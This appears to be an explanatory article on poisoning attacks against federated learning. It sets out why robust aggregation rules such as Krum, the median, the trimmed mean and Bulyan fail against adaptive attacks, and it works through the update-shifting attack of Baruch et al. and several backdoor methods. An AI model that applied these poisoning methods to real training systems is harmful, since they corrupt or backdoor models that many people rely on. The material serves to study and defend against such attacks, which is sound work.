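# Why distance-based and majority-based defences fail against adaptive poisoning of federated learning

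## Federated learning and poisoning attacks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a central machine, which merges them into a shared model. The name comes from Google, which wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting any of it. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) set out the method that most systems still follow. Google has since used federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

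The central machine never sees the data, so it cannot check whether a participant trained honestly. In a poisoning attack, a participant sends a harmful change that damages the model for everyone. Most defences compare the participants' changes with one another, because the central machine has nothing else to examine.

### One round of training

In federated learning, the participants are called clients and the central machine is called the server. The model is a list of d numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors.

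In each round, the server picks some of the clients, usually at random, and sends them the current parameters. Each client then trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small random batch of its examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest), moves the parameters a little the opposite way, and repeats with the next batch. It then sends the server its update, which is its final parameters minus the ones it received. The server combines the updates into one using an aggregation rule, adds the result to the shared model, and starts again with a new selection of clients. In some systems, clients send the whole retrained model instead, which is equivalent for the rules discussed here.

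Federated averaging, the standard aggregation rule, weights each client in proportion to its number of examples. In the largest experiment by McMahan and colleagues, the clients were more than 500,000 people who had posted on a social network, 200 of whom took part in each round, and the model had about 4.95 million parameters. Federated averaging reached the target accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 for a version in which each client computed only one gradient per round. Clients therefore do a lot of computation between contacts with the server, and none of it is visible to the server.

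Federated learning deployments are either cross-device or cross-silo. A cross-device deployment has thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, each of which rarely takes part. A cross-silo deployment has at most about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals, and all of them normally take part in every round.

### Why a plain average gives no protection

Suppose a server averages the values that five equally weighted clients send for a single parameter. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. If the fifth also sent a value near 1, the average would be about 1. But an attacker controls the fifth client and wants the average to be −10. The honest values add up to 4, so the attacker sends −54, and the server computes (4 − 54) / 5 = −10.

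The same calculation works for any target value, and the client can repeat it for every parameter. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved the general case in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). For n clients with equal weights, a malicious client that wants the average to equal some vector U sends nU minus the sum of all the other updates. With unequal weights, it rescales the terms. The attack works against any weighted average unless the server gives the malicious client a weight of zero, and to do that the server would have to know which client is malicious.

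The client does not need to know the honest values exactly. If it guesses that they add up to 3.5 when they really add up to 4, it sends −53.5 and the average is −9.9. Dividing by n also shrinks the error in the guess.

Most federated learning software nevertheless uses plain averaging. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, examined fourteen platforms from companies and universities and found a defence against poisoning in three.

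### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a client trains on but leaves its software alone. The crudest form is label flipping. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker relabels every example of class y as 9 − y, so that pictures of a 2 carry the label 7. The client then trains as usual and sends a bad update. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes subtler versions, in which the attacker keeps the labels correct and changes the images slightly.

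The attacker can instead take over the client's software and write the update directly, which the literature usually calls model poisoning. The −54 above is an example, because no training produced it.

Any poisoned dataset ends up as some update, so *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning. A defence that stopped every harmful update would also stop poisoned data, but a defence that stopped all poisoned data seems unlikely to stop every harmful update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training data can make it 54, but an attacker who controls the update can submit 54. *Advances and Open Problems* conjectures that update poisoning is strictly more powerful than data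 poisoning, but reports no known formal proof.

Poisoning updates is a stronger attack than poisoning data, but it is harder to carry out. To poison data, an attacker only needs to influence what the device records. To poison updates, the attacker has to break into the device and keep control of it. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this limits a realistic attacker to about 0.01 percent of the clients in a large phone network, compared with 0.1 percent for data poisoning.

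Attacks also differ in their goals. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen and leaves its general accuracy unchanged. An attacker might train the model to label green cars as birds while it classifies every other picture correctly. Backdoors are hard to notice because the model still does well on the usual accuracy test. Mild untargeted attacks can also be hard to notice, because a company whose model reaches 80 percent accuracy has no way of knowing that it would have reached 85 percent without the attack.

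The two distinctions overlap in practice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 15 attacks and 17 defences in *SoK* and found that attackers mostly use update poisoning for untargeted damage and data poisoning for backdoors. Some backdoor attacks use both kinds of poisoning. The malicious client trains on doctored examples and then multiplies its update by roughly n, which cancels the server's division by n and replaces the shared model with the backdoored one.

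### What the attacker controls and knows

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker can do. The work discussed here assumes that the server is honest and that the attacker controls f of the n clients. It does not cover corrupt servers or outsiders who intercept traffic. The f clients can share information and coordinate what they send. Many papers call them Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for components that may behave in any way.

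The most disputed of these assumptions is how large f can be. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, allow any share below half, on the grounds that an attacker with half the clients could easily succeed. Studies of untargeted attacks have commonly assumed that 20 to 50 percent of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that 25 percent of Gboard's installations, which number about a billion, would mean 250 million hijacked phones.

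They also tested plain averaging with the shares of malicious clients they consider realistic and concluded that it is highly robust, but their results are more mixed. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, poisoned data from 0.1 percent of clients reduced accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 percent, while poisoned updates from only 0.01 percent reduced it to 73.4 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that a fall from 85 to around 80 percent would matter to a commercial service. With simple defences in place, the attacks usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when 1 percent of clients were malicious.

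This is consistent with the proof that one client can move the average anywhere, because the proof concerns a round in which a malicious client takes part. If the server draws 50 clients per round and one client in 10,000 is malicious, a malicious client takes part in about one round in 200, and the honest rounds in between can repair some of the damage. Many published attacks assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, without this sampling. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a system draws 10 of its 100 clients each round, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 percent chance of getting at least four into a round. When they reran well-known attacks under tighter conditions, several lost much of their effect, and results varied considerably between datasets. None of this protects a consortium of ten hospitals, where every member takes part in every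 round and one malicious member is already 10 percent of the clients. The argument against worrying there is that the members have contracts with each other and professional staff maintaining their software.

The attacker knows the current model, because the server sends it to every selected client, but may not know the honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it knows all of them, which is the right choice for a proof meant to hold against any attacker. This is less plausible in a running system, where a malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest client before computing its own update, and might miss the deadline. Fang and colleagues therefore test both a full-knowledge attacker, as an upper bound on the threat, and a partial-knowledge attacker that sees only the data and models on the clients it controls. Those clients hold ordinary data, so the partial-knowledge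 attacker can still train on it honestly to estimate roughly what an honest update looks like in the current round.

The attacker may also know the aggregation rule, because a company may publish it to earn users' trust. If the rule is not public, the attacker can guess one and design its updates against that. Fang and colleagues found that such updates often do harm under other rules too, though to varying degrees.

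### What makes an attack adaptive

Suppose the server in the example now discards any value more than 0.5 away from the middle one and averages the rest. This blocks the −54, but a malicious client that knows the cutoff can send 0.5 instead. The middle value of the five is 1.0, so 0.5 just passes, and the average drops from 1.0 to 0.9. The attacker has lost nearly all of its power within a single round, but it can still push the average in the same direction in every round it joins.

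This second attack is adaptive. The term comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and staying within the limits of the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can see the change and try again, which makes this a much harder test than attacks designed before the defence existed.

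Even a defender who knows this can get it wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had themselves tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. Each needed an attack tuned to it. Their subject was adversarial examples rather than federated learning, but the difficulty of attacking one's own defence properly is much the same. (Some writers on federated learning use "adaptive" for an attacker that changes its behaviour as training goes on. An attack can be adaptive in that sense without taking any account of the defence.)

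### Why honest updates differ

The cutoff of 0.5 was convenient because the honest values in the example were so close together. In practice, the spread of the honest values determines how far an attacker can deviate without being detected. Measuring this spread requires three standard quantities.

The mean is the ordinary average. The standard deviation, written σ, measures how far values typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. For 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the mean is 1.0 and σ is about 0.07. The value −54 is nearly 800 standard deviations from the mean. The adaptive attacker's 0.5 is about seven away, which is still unusual by this measure.

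Euclidean distance extends the idea from one parameter to a whole update. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two updates in each parameter. The updates (1, 2) and (4, 6) differ by 3 and 4, so their distance is 5. With many parameters, small differences add up to a large distance. If each of the d parameters varies with the same σ, an honest update typically lies about σ times the square root of d from the mean. For the 4.95-million-parameter model above, that is roughly 2,200σ, even if no single parameter is unusual.

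Honest updates vary partly by chance because each client computes its gradients on random batches. Even clients with identical data would send slightly different updates, scattered around the gradient that the full data would give. Blanchard and colleagues note that the standard deviation of this scatter, σ, is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves σ.

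The other cause is that clients have different data, which larger batches do not change. Data are heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), when their distribution differs from client to client. *Advances and Open Problems* sorts these differences into several kinds. People's handwriting slants differently even when they write the same word. Pictures of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos. Parked cars are covered in snow in winter in some places but not in others, and two people who type the same words may want a different next word. Some clients also have far more data than others. The time of day matters too, because phones tend to train at night while charging, so the clients available at any moment come disproportionately from certain parts of the world.

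McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit and distributed them so that most of their 100 clients had examples of only two digits. An honest client with only 3s and 8s pulls the model towards recognising those digits, and its update looks quite unlike that of a client with 1s and 7s. Federated averaging still worked, but with one typical setting it took 229 rounds to reach 99 percent accuracy, compared with 20 when every client had a random mixture of digits.

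This variation makes a malicious update harder to detect. If the four honest values in the example are instead 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0, the mean is still 1.0, but σ is about 0.68, and the malicious 0.5 lies well within one standard deviation of the mean. It is closer to the mean than two of the honest values. A cutoff tight enough to exclude it would also exclude those two clients, whose unusual data a shared model is supposed to learn from.

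Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are the best-known replacements for the plain average. They depend on two assumptions about the clients' updates. The proximity assumption is that honest updates lie close together and that an update close to them does little harm. The honest-majority assumption is that honest clients send more than half of the updates combined in a round, or a larger share if the rule requires it.

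## How robust aggregation rules use distance and majority

Suppose five clients send the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 10 for one parameter, and the client that sends 10 is malicious. The mean of the four honest values is 1.25, but the mean of all five is 3.0. A robust aggregation rule should return a value near 1.25 even though the server does not know which client is malicious.

Krum and the geometric median compare whole updates, while the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. Bulyan combines the two approaches.

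### Krum

In Krum, a rule introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, the server scores each update by summing its squared Euclidean distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, where n is the number of clients and f is the number assumed to be malicious. With five clients and f = 1, each score uses the two nearest updates. The server then keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

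| Value sent | Two nearest values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 (or 1.6) | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 1.6 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.6 and 1.3 | 70.56 + 75.69 = 146.25 |

Krum returns 1.1. If the malicious client had sent a million instead of 10, the honest clients' scores and the result would have been the same.

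Counting only near neighbours is essential. A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. It withstands one malicious client, but two can defeat it. Suppose the four honest values stay the same, one malicious client sends 100 and a second sends 21. The average of all six values is then exactly 21. Since the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, the server picks 21. Krum leaves the most distant updates out of each score, so an extreme value can no longer move the centre towards the second malicious client's value.

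Blanchard and colleagues also considered searching for the tightest group of n − f updates. With 100 clients and f = 20, the server would have to check more than 10²⁰ groups, whereas Krum needs only the 4,950 pairwise distances between updates.

Krum allows f malicious clients out of n as long as 2f + 2 < n, which means at most 48 out of 100. The proof uses both the honest-majority and the proximity assumption. Suppose Krum selects a malicious update. At least n − 2f − 2 of its n − f − 2 neighbours must be honest, and the limit on f makes that number positive, so the selected update has at least one honest neighbour. Its score is also no higher than that of any honest update. An honest update has f + 1 non-neighbours, of which at most f are malicious, so at least one honest update is at least as far away as every neighbour. Each distance in an honest score is therefore no greater than the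 distance between some pair of honest updates. The proof shows that if honest updates lie close together, a selected malicious update must lie close to them too, but it does not show that the selected update is honest.

The theorem also requires the honest spread to be small compared with the true gradient g, the one that honest clients estimate from their random batches. The condition is η√d·σ < ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and

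η² = 2 × [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

In the example, η is about 4.2 and σ about 0.23. Their product is 0.97, which is less than the honest mean of 1.25, so the condition holds if that mean is used as the gradient. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, η rises to about 36. The length of g is √d times the typical size of its entries, so a typical entry would have to be more than about 36 times σ. This is hard to meet unless the batches are very large.

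When the condition holds, Krum's expected output is within an angle α of the true gradient, where sin α = η√d·σ / ‖g‖. Under further conditions on the error function and the step sizes, training then reaches a region where the error is almost flat. But the gradient shrinks as the model approaches that region, while σ need not, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that malicious clients can then exploit the noise to bias the server's choice. The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient, so it does not cover heterogeneous data.

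Krum discards every client's update but one. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, m = 4 gives an average of exactly 1.25. Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites several comparisons in which it beats Krum on robustness and speed.

Blanchard and colleagues proved resilience for a version of Multi-Krum that reruns Krum after removing each winner, but left open whether the server could take the m best-scoring updates at once. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) later counted one more neighbour in each score, which raised the limit to f < n/2, and proved a resilience property for the resulting rule. Bareilles and colleagues use the same neighbour count and present their robustness proof as the first for Multi-Krum. They seem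 to overlook the earlier proof, though their measure of robustness is different. In the example, the extra neighbour changes Krum's winner from 1.1 to 1.3.

### The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that work on one parameter at a time. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values of each parameter and takes the middle one, which is 1.3 in the example. For the trimmed mean, it removes the largest and smallest fraction β of the values and averages the rest. With β = 1/5, it drops 1.0 and 10 and returns about 1.33.

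The median tolerates any f below n/2 in principle, and the server does not need to know f. The trimmed mean needs β to be at least f/n and below one half, so the server must assume an upper limit on f. Too large a β discards useful information from honest clients.

Both rules rely on an honest majority to keep the result within the range of the honest values. If fewer than half of the values are malicious, there is always an honest value at or below the median and another at or above it. A malicious value that survives the trimming must also have honest values on both sides, because there are too few malicious clients to fill either trimmed end. Both rules also need the proximity assumption, because lying between two honest values limits the attacker's influence only if those values are close together.

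Yin and colleagues assume that all examples come from one distribution and that each client holds N of them. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d, the errors in the trained model are of the order of

- f/(n√N) + 1/√(nN) for the trimmed mean
- f/(n√N) + 1/√(nN) + 1/N for the median.

The factor 1/√N is the noise in one client's gradient. Averaging over n clients reduces this noise to 1/√(nN), and the malicious clients add a bias in proportion to their share f/n. With 60,000 examples divided among 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, both terms for the trimmed mean are about 0.004, so the attack roughly doubles the error. The malicious term is the larger one when f exceeds √n. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the trimmed mean's rate when the loss (the model's error as a function of its parameters) is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single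 lowest point). The median matches this rate if each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients.

The rate for the median requires the gradients to have bounded variance and each entry to have bounded skewness, which measures how lopsided its distribution is. The rate for the trimmed mean requires a stronger condition, that extreme values of each entry become exponentially rare.

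The dependence on d is a more serious restriction. The median's theorems hold only if f/n, a skewness term and √(d·log(…)/(n − f)) add up to less than one half. To keep the last term below one half, the number of honest clients must be more than 4d times the logarithm. The 4.95-million-parameter model of McMahan and colleagues would need at least 20 million honest clients in a single round, so the theorems do not cover neural networks of ordinary size. The trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to d.

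Other work has found that both rules perform poorly in high dimensions. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that the variance of the gradients is bounded in every direction. Under that assumption, both rules have an error of at least order σ√(d·f/n), whereas the best known estimators achieve σ√(f/n). *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) acknowledges that the dependence on d is not optimal, but uses both rules because they are simple, fast and good in low dimensions.

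The median and the trimmed mean also worked well when Yin and colleagues trained models on MNIST with malicious clients that flipped their labels. In a linear classifier with 40 clients, two of them malicious, the attack reduced accuracy under plain averaging from 88.0 to 76.8 percent, while accuracy was 87.2 percent under the median and 86.9 percent under the trimmed mean. In a neural network with ten clients, one of them malicious, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 94.3 to 77.3 percent, while it was 87.4 percent under the median and 90.7 percent under the trimmed mean.

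These results support the rules. Flipped labels produce updates of moderate size, so the rules did more than filter out extreme values. Many failures in distributed training are also accidental, and a crashed machine, a faulty sensor or a mislabelled dataset does not adapt to the aggregation rule. But the tests were easy because each client had a random share of the data, which kept honest updates close together, and because the attack was not tailored to the defence.

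### The geometric median

The geometric median of the updates x₁, …, xₙ is the point y that minimises the sum of the distances ‖y − xᵢ‖. Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the average instead. Each update can be pictured as pulling y towards itself. With squared distances, the pull grows with distance, so a malicious client gains influence by sending an update that is farther away. With unsquared distances, every update pulls equally hard however far away it is. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) accordingly describes the geometric median as a kind of majority vote. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 1.3 in the example.

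A rule's breakdown point is the share of malicious clients at which it can no longer guarantee anything. For the geometric median this is one half, as *Distributed Robust Learning* (2014) notes, but the guarantee becomes weak well before that. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses a bound under which the geometric median lies no farther from the honest mean than 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the distance from that mean to the farthest honest update, where f of the n clients are malicious. The factor is about 2.7 with 20 percent malicious clients, 6 with 40 percent and 51 with 49 percent. It stays finite as long as most clients are honest, and the distance it multiplies is small when the honest updates are close together. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the one-half limit applies to the malicious clients' share of the total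 weight instead.

Pillutla and colleagues chose the geometric median partly for privacy. Many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only a combination of the updates to the server. Without the individual updates, the server cannot easily run Krum, but it can approximate the geometric median with a few rounds of weighted averaging. This takes about three times as much communication as a plain average. Under their threat model, clients may send any update but must follow the protocol during the averaging.

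*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* applies the geometric median to batch averages instead of individual updates. The server divides the clients into batches and averages the updates within each one. Averaging reduces the random variation, so the averages of honest batches lie closer together than individual honest updates would. But one malicious client corrupts its whole batch, which makes the limit on f stricter. With 100 clients in 20 batches, ten malicious clients in ten different batches are enough to remove the honest majority.

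### Why a small distance can still do harm

Bareilles and colleagues propose a measure for comparing the robustness of different rules. They divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest mean by the average squared distance of the honest updates from that mean. For Krum in the example, this ratio is 0.15² / 0.0525, or about 0.43. The robustness coefficient κ* is the largest value the ratio can reach for any set of updates and any choice of n − f honest clients. The definition does not require clients to have similar data, but for a given κ*, a rule's output can be further from the honest mean when the honest updates are more spread out.

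No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). For example, suppose that f = 3 and that seven of ten clients send 0 while three send 1. If the three are malicious, the honest clients agree perfectly and the rule must return 0. But the three could instead be honest and three of the zeros malicious, in which case the honest mean is 3/7. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so the rule must return 0 in the second case too. Its squared error is then 3/4 of the variance among the honest clients, which equals f/(n − 2f).

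With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, this minimum is 0.125. Bareilles and colleagues place Krum's coefficient between 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's, with m = 90, between 0.5 and 2.6. For the geometric median, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves an upper limit of 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))², or about 5.1. Any finite coefficient rules out an arbitrarily large deviation like the −54 that defeated the plain average.

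In a large model, however, these limits still allow large errors. In the 4.95-million-parameter model, a coefficient of 6.6 allows the output to be about 5,700σ from the honest mean, 2.6 times as far as a typical honest update. Even a rule with the minimum coefficient could be off by nearly 800σ in the worst case.

Distance from the honest mean is also a poor measure of harm. Of two deviations of the same length, one may be random noise that later rounds average out, while the other may raise the error as fast as possible or train the model to misclassify green cars. Krum's theorem limits the angle between the rule's output and the true gradient, but that gradient reflects the error over all the data, so errors on the handful of inputs a backdoor affects contribute little to it.

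For strongly convex losses, the theorems of Yin and colleagues limit how far the final model can be from the best one. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, and for them the theorems guarantee only that the gradient becomes small at some point in training. A poor model can also have a small gradient. Pillutla and colleagues bound the excess error without assuming convexity, but their bound depends on how far the honest clients' own models are from the optimum. It also concerns the error averaged over all clients' data, so it does not rule out a backdoor.

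### One large change among millions, and Bulyan

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, built an attack that exploits this gap. They argue that convergence is not enough, because an attacker can steer training towards a bad model while all of Krum's guarantees hold. They object that Euclidean distance adds up the differences in all parameters, so a large change to one parameter barely alters the total when the model has many parameters.

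Suppose each of the model's d parameters varies independently among honest clients with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ². A malicious client submits the honest mean with one parameter shifted by a. Its squared distance to an honest update is about dσ² + a², which is less than 2dσ² when a is below σ√d. For the 4.95-million-parameter model, the attacker can shift one parameter by about 2,200σ and still look more central than an honest client. A shift of 100σ would raise the squared distance by only 0.2 percent.

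Krum makes this worse because it returns the update it selects without averaging it with the others, so the altered parameter enters the model at full strength. El Mhamdi and colleagues found the attack highly effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) describes a related weakness, in which the corrupted values are scattered across clients. With five clients and five parameters, for example, a different client's value could be corrupted for each parameter. Every update would then contain a corrupted value, so any rule that returns one client's update would return a corrupted update. The coordinate-wise median has four honest values out of five for each parameter, so it tolerates the corrupted one. It also stops the single-parameter attack, because the altered value is an outlier for that parameter.

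Bulyan, the rule that El Mhamdi and colleagues propose, therefore adds a check on each parameter to Krum:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the winner into a selected set, until the set holds n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

With seven clients and f = 1, Krum selects five updates. Suppose their values for one parameter are again 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 10, where the 10 belongs to an update that looks ordinary in every other parameter. The server averages the three values nearest the median of 1.3, which are 1.3, 1.1 and either 1.0 or 1.6, and excludes the 10.

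Bulyan's first step relies on the distance between whole updates, and its second on the distance between values of each parameter. Both steps also need an honest majority, and together they require n ≥ 4f + 3, where f of the n participants are malicious. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) gives two reasons for this stricter limit. Krum must still have enough updates to choose from in its last run, and honest updates must be a majority of the selected set even if Krum has selected every malicious one. In a consortium of ten hospitals, the median tolerates up to four malicious members, Krum three and Bulyan one.

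Like Krum, Bulyan also requires honest updates to have a small spread. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) applies the same variance condition to both rules, with the same factor η. Its version of Bulyan ends the first step two updates earlier, after selecting n − 2f − 2, so that Krum's final run still has the 2f + 3 updates it needs.

In return, the amount by which an attacker can shift any single parameter falls from the order of σ√d to the order of σ. In the experiments of El Mhamdi and colleagues, Bulyan withstood their attack, and training converged as if only honest clients had taken part, although it needed larger batches. But the limit applies to each parameter separately, so an attacker can still shift all d parameters by about σ in the same update, as Baruch and colleagues later did.

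## Small shifts within the honest spread: the attack of Baruch et al.

Bulyan stops an attacker from hiding one large change among millions of ordinary values, the trick described in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* does the reverse. It changes every parameter, but each only by an amount that honest values often reach by chance. It has three steps:

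1. Each of the f malicious clients trains honestly on its own data and passes the result to the attacker.
2. For each parameter, the attacker computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these f values.
3. The attacker chooses a number z, and all f clients send the same update, with the value μ + zσ for each parameter.

The attacker never sees an honest client's update, so it relies on the malicious clients' data being similar enough to everyone else's that their μ and σ are close to those of the honest clients. With twelve malicious clients, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.29σ (σ/√12), and the estimated σ by about a fifth. The errors in the mean vary randomly across parameters, so they only slightly weaken a shift that pushes every parameter in the same direction.

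The attacker can also reverse the direction of the shift. *FedSECA* (2024) writes the attack as μ − zσ, which is equally well hidden because the normal distribution is symmetric.

### How large the shift can be

Baruch and colleagues derive z from the version of the trimmed mean that Bulyan uses in its second step, which averages the n − 2f values closest to the median. This rule cannot discard the malicious value if that value is the median.

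With n = 50 clients, of which f = 24 are malicious, a majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients whose values lie further out than its own. The sorted list then has 24 honest values at the bottom, 24 malicious ones in the middle and two honest ones at the top, so the median is malicious. In general, the attacker needs s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f such clients, where the brackets mean rounding down.

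To find the largest z that leaves s honest clients further out, the paper assumes that honest values follow a normal distribution. Φ(z) is the share of that distribution below μ + zσ. The first version of the paper requires Φ(z) to be less than (n − s)/n, which is 48/50 = 0.96 in the example. A table of the normal distribution then gives z = 1.75.

But the two outlying clients have to come from the 26 honest ones, so the calculation should divide by 26 instead of 50. The limit is then 24/26, or about 0.92, and z falls to about 1.43. Zhang and colleagues use this form in their benchmark. One of the NeurIPS 2019 reviews of Baruch et al.'s paper also states the submitted condition with (n − f − s)/(n − f) as the limit. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives a z of about 1.5 for the same numbers of clients.

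The attacker's chances depend on which z is used. At z = 1.75, about one of the 26 honest clients is expected to lie further out, and the probability that at least two do, as the attack requires, is about 28 percent for any one parameter. At z = 1.43 it is about 60 percent. The first version's claim that the malicious value becomes the median "with high probability" is too strong in either case. Still, controlling the median in 60 percent of a million parameters is a substantial attack, and the median also moves a long way when the malicious value narrowly misses becoming it.

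Against some rules, a small shift has no advantage over a large one. Raising one client's value never lowers the coordinate-wise median, so a malicious client that sent an enormous value would move the median at least as far as one that sent a slightly raised value. The same is true of the trimmed mean of Yin and colleagues, which drops a fixed number of values from each end. Keeping the shift small matters against rules that discard whatever is far from the rest, such as Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean around the median. Baruch and colleagues stress that the same update works against all the defences they examined, so the attacker need not know which one the server uses.

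### Why Krum selects the shifted update

Krum chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. Suppose again, for simplicity, that the d parameters vary independently among honest clients, each normally distributed with the same σ. Each honest update then lies at a squared distance of about dσ² from the mean. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ², because the variances of independent deviations add.

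The malicious update lies at a squared distance of z²dσ² from the mean, so its squared distance to an honest update is about (1 + z²)dσ². The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². When z is below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to each other. Even a single malicious client would then get the lowest score.

The attacker can use a larger shift if all malicious clients send the same update. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 51 − 12 − 2 = 37 nearest neighbours. For a malicious update, 11 of these are copies at distance zero and 26 are honest, so the score is 26(1 + z²)dσ². When z is above 1, an honest update's 37 nearest neighbours are all honest, and its score is 74dσ². The malicious score is lower when 26(1 + z²) < 74, which holds for z up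 to about 1.36.

Between 1 and 1.36, the malicious update is further from the honest clients than they are from one another, and it is selected only because of its copies. A server that checked for duplicates would immediately find the twelve identical updates, but none of these rules checks for them. Estimating the mean from twelve clients adds about dσ²/12 to each distance, which lowers the attacker's limit only slightly, from 1.36 to about 1.33.

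The honest-majority assumption holds in this calculation, since 39 of the 51 clients are honest. Honest updates are also close together, as the proximity assumption requires, if "close" means within their typical distance of σ√d. But the proximity assumption also requires that an update at that distance do little harm, and this part fails. An honest update's deviation is random, so it tends to cancel against the deviations of other clients and other rounds. The malicious deviation is the same size but always points the same way. Over 100 rounds, random deviations of σ in one parameter add up to about 10σ, whereas a constant shift of σ adds up to 100σ.

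Bulyan combines Krum with a trimmed mean, and Baruch and colleagues reason that an update that can pass each step separately should also pass the two combined. Bulyan's first step also helps the attacker by discarding 2f updates. If Krum selects all twelve malicious updates, they make up 44 percent of the 27 updates that reach the second step.

### When the shift outweighs the gradient

The damage done by a shift of zσ depends on its size relative to the honest update. If the honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for a parameter, σ is about 0.07, and a shift of −1.5σ only moves the mean from 1.0 to about 0.9. If they send 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0, the mean is again 1.0 but σ is about 0.68, so a shift of −1.5σ moves the mean to about 0 and the parameter barely changes in that round.

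Across the whole model, the shift has length zσ√d, and its effect depends on how this compares with ‖g‖, the length of the true gradient. Early in training the gradient is large, and the model improves despite the attack. Once ‖g‖ has shrunk to about zσ√d, the shift can cancel the gradient, and training stalls before the gradient reaches zero. Consistent with this, *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that the accuracy of Krum and the trimmed mean dropped significantly after the early iterations in its test on MNIST with z = 1.5 and 30 percent malicious clients.

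None of this contradicts Krum's theorem, because the theorem requires η√d·σ < ‖g‖ and the attack works where this condition fails. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, η is about 23.5. When the condition holds, a shift with z = 1 is therefore less than a twentieth as long as the gradient and can hardly do harm.

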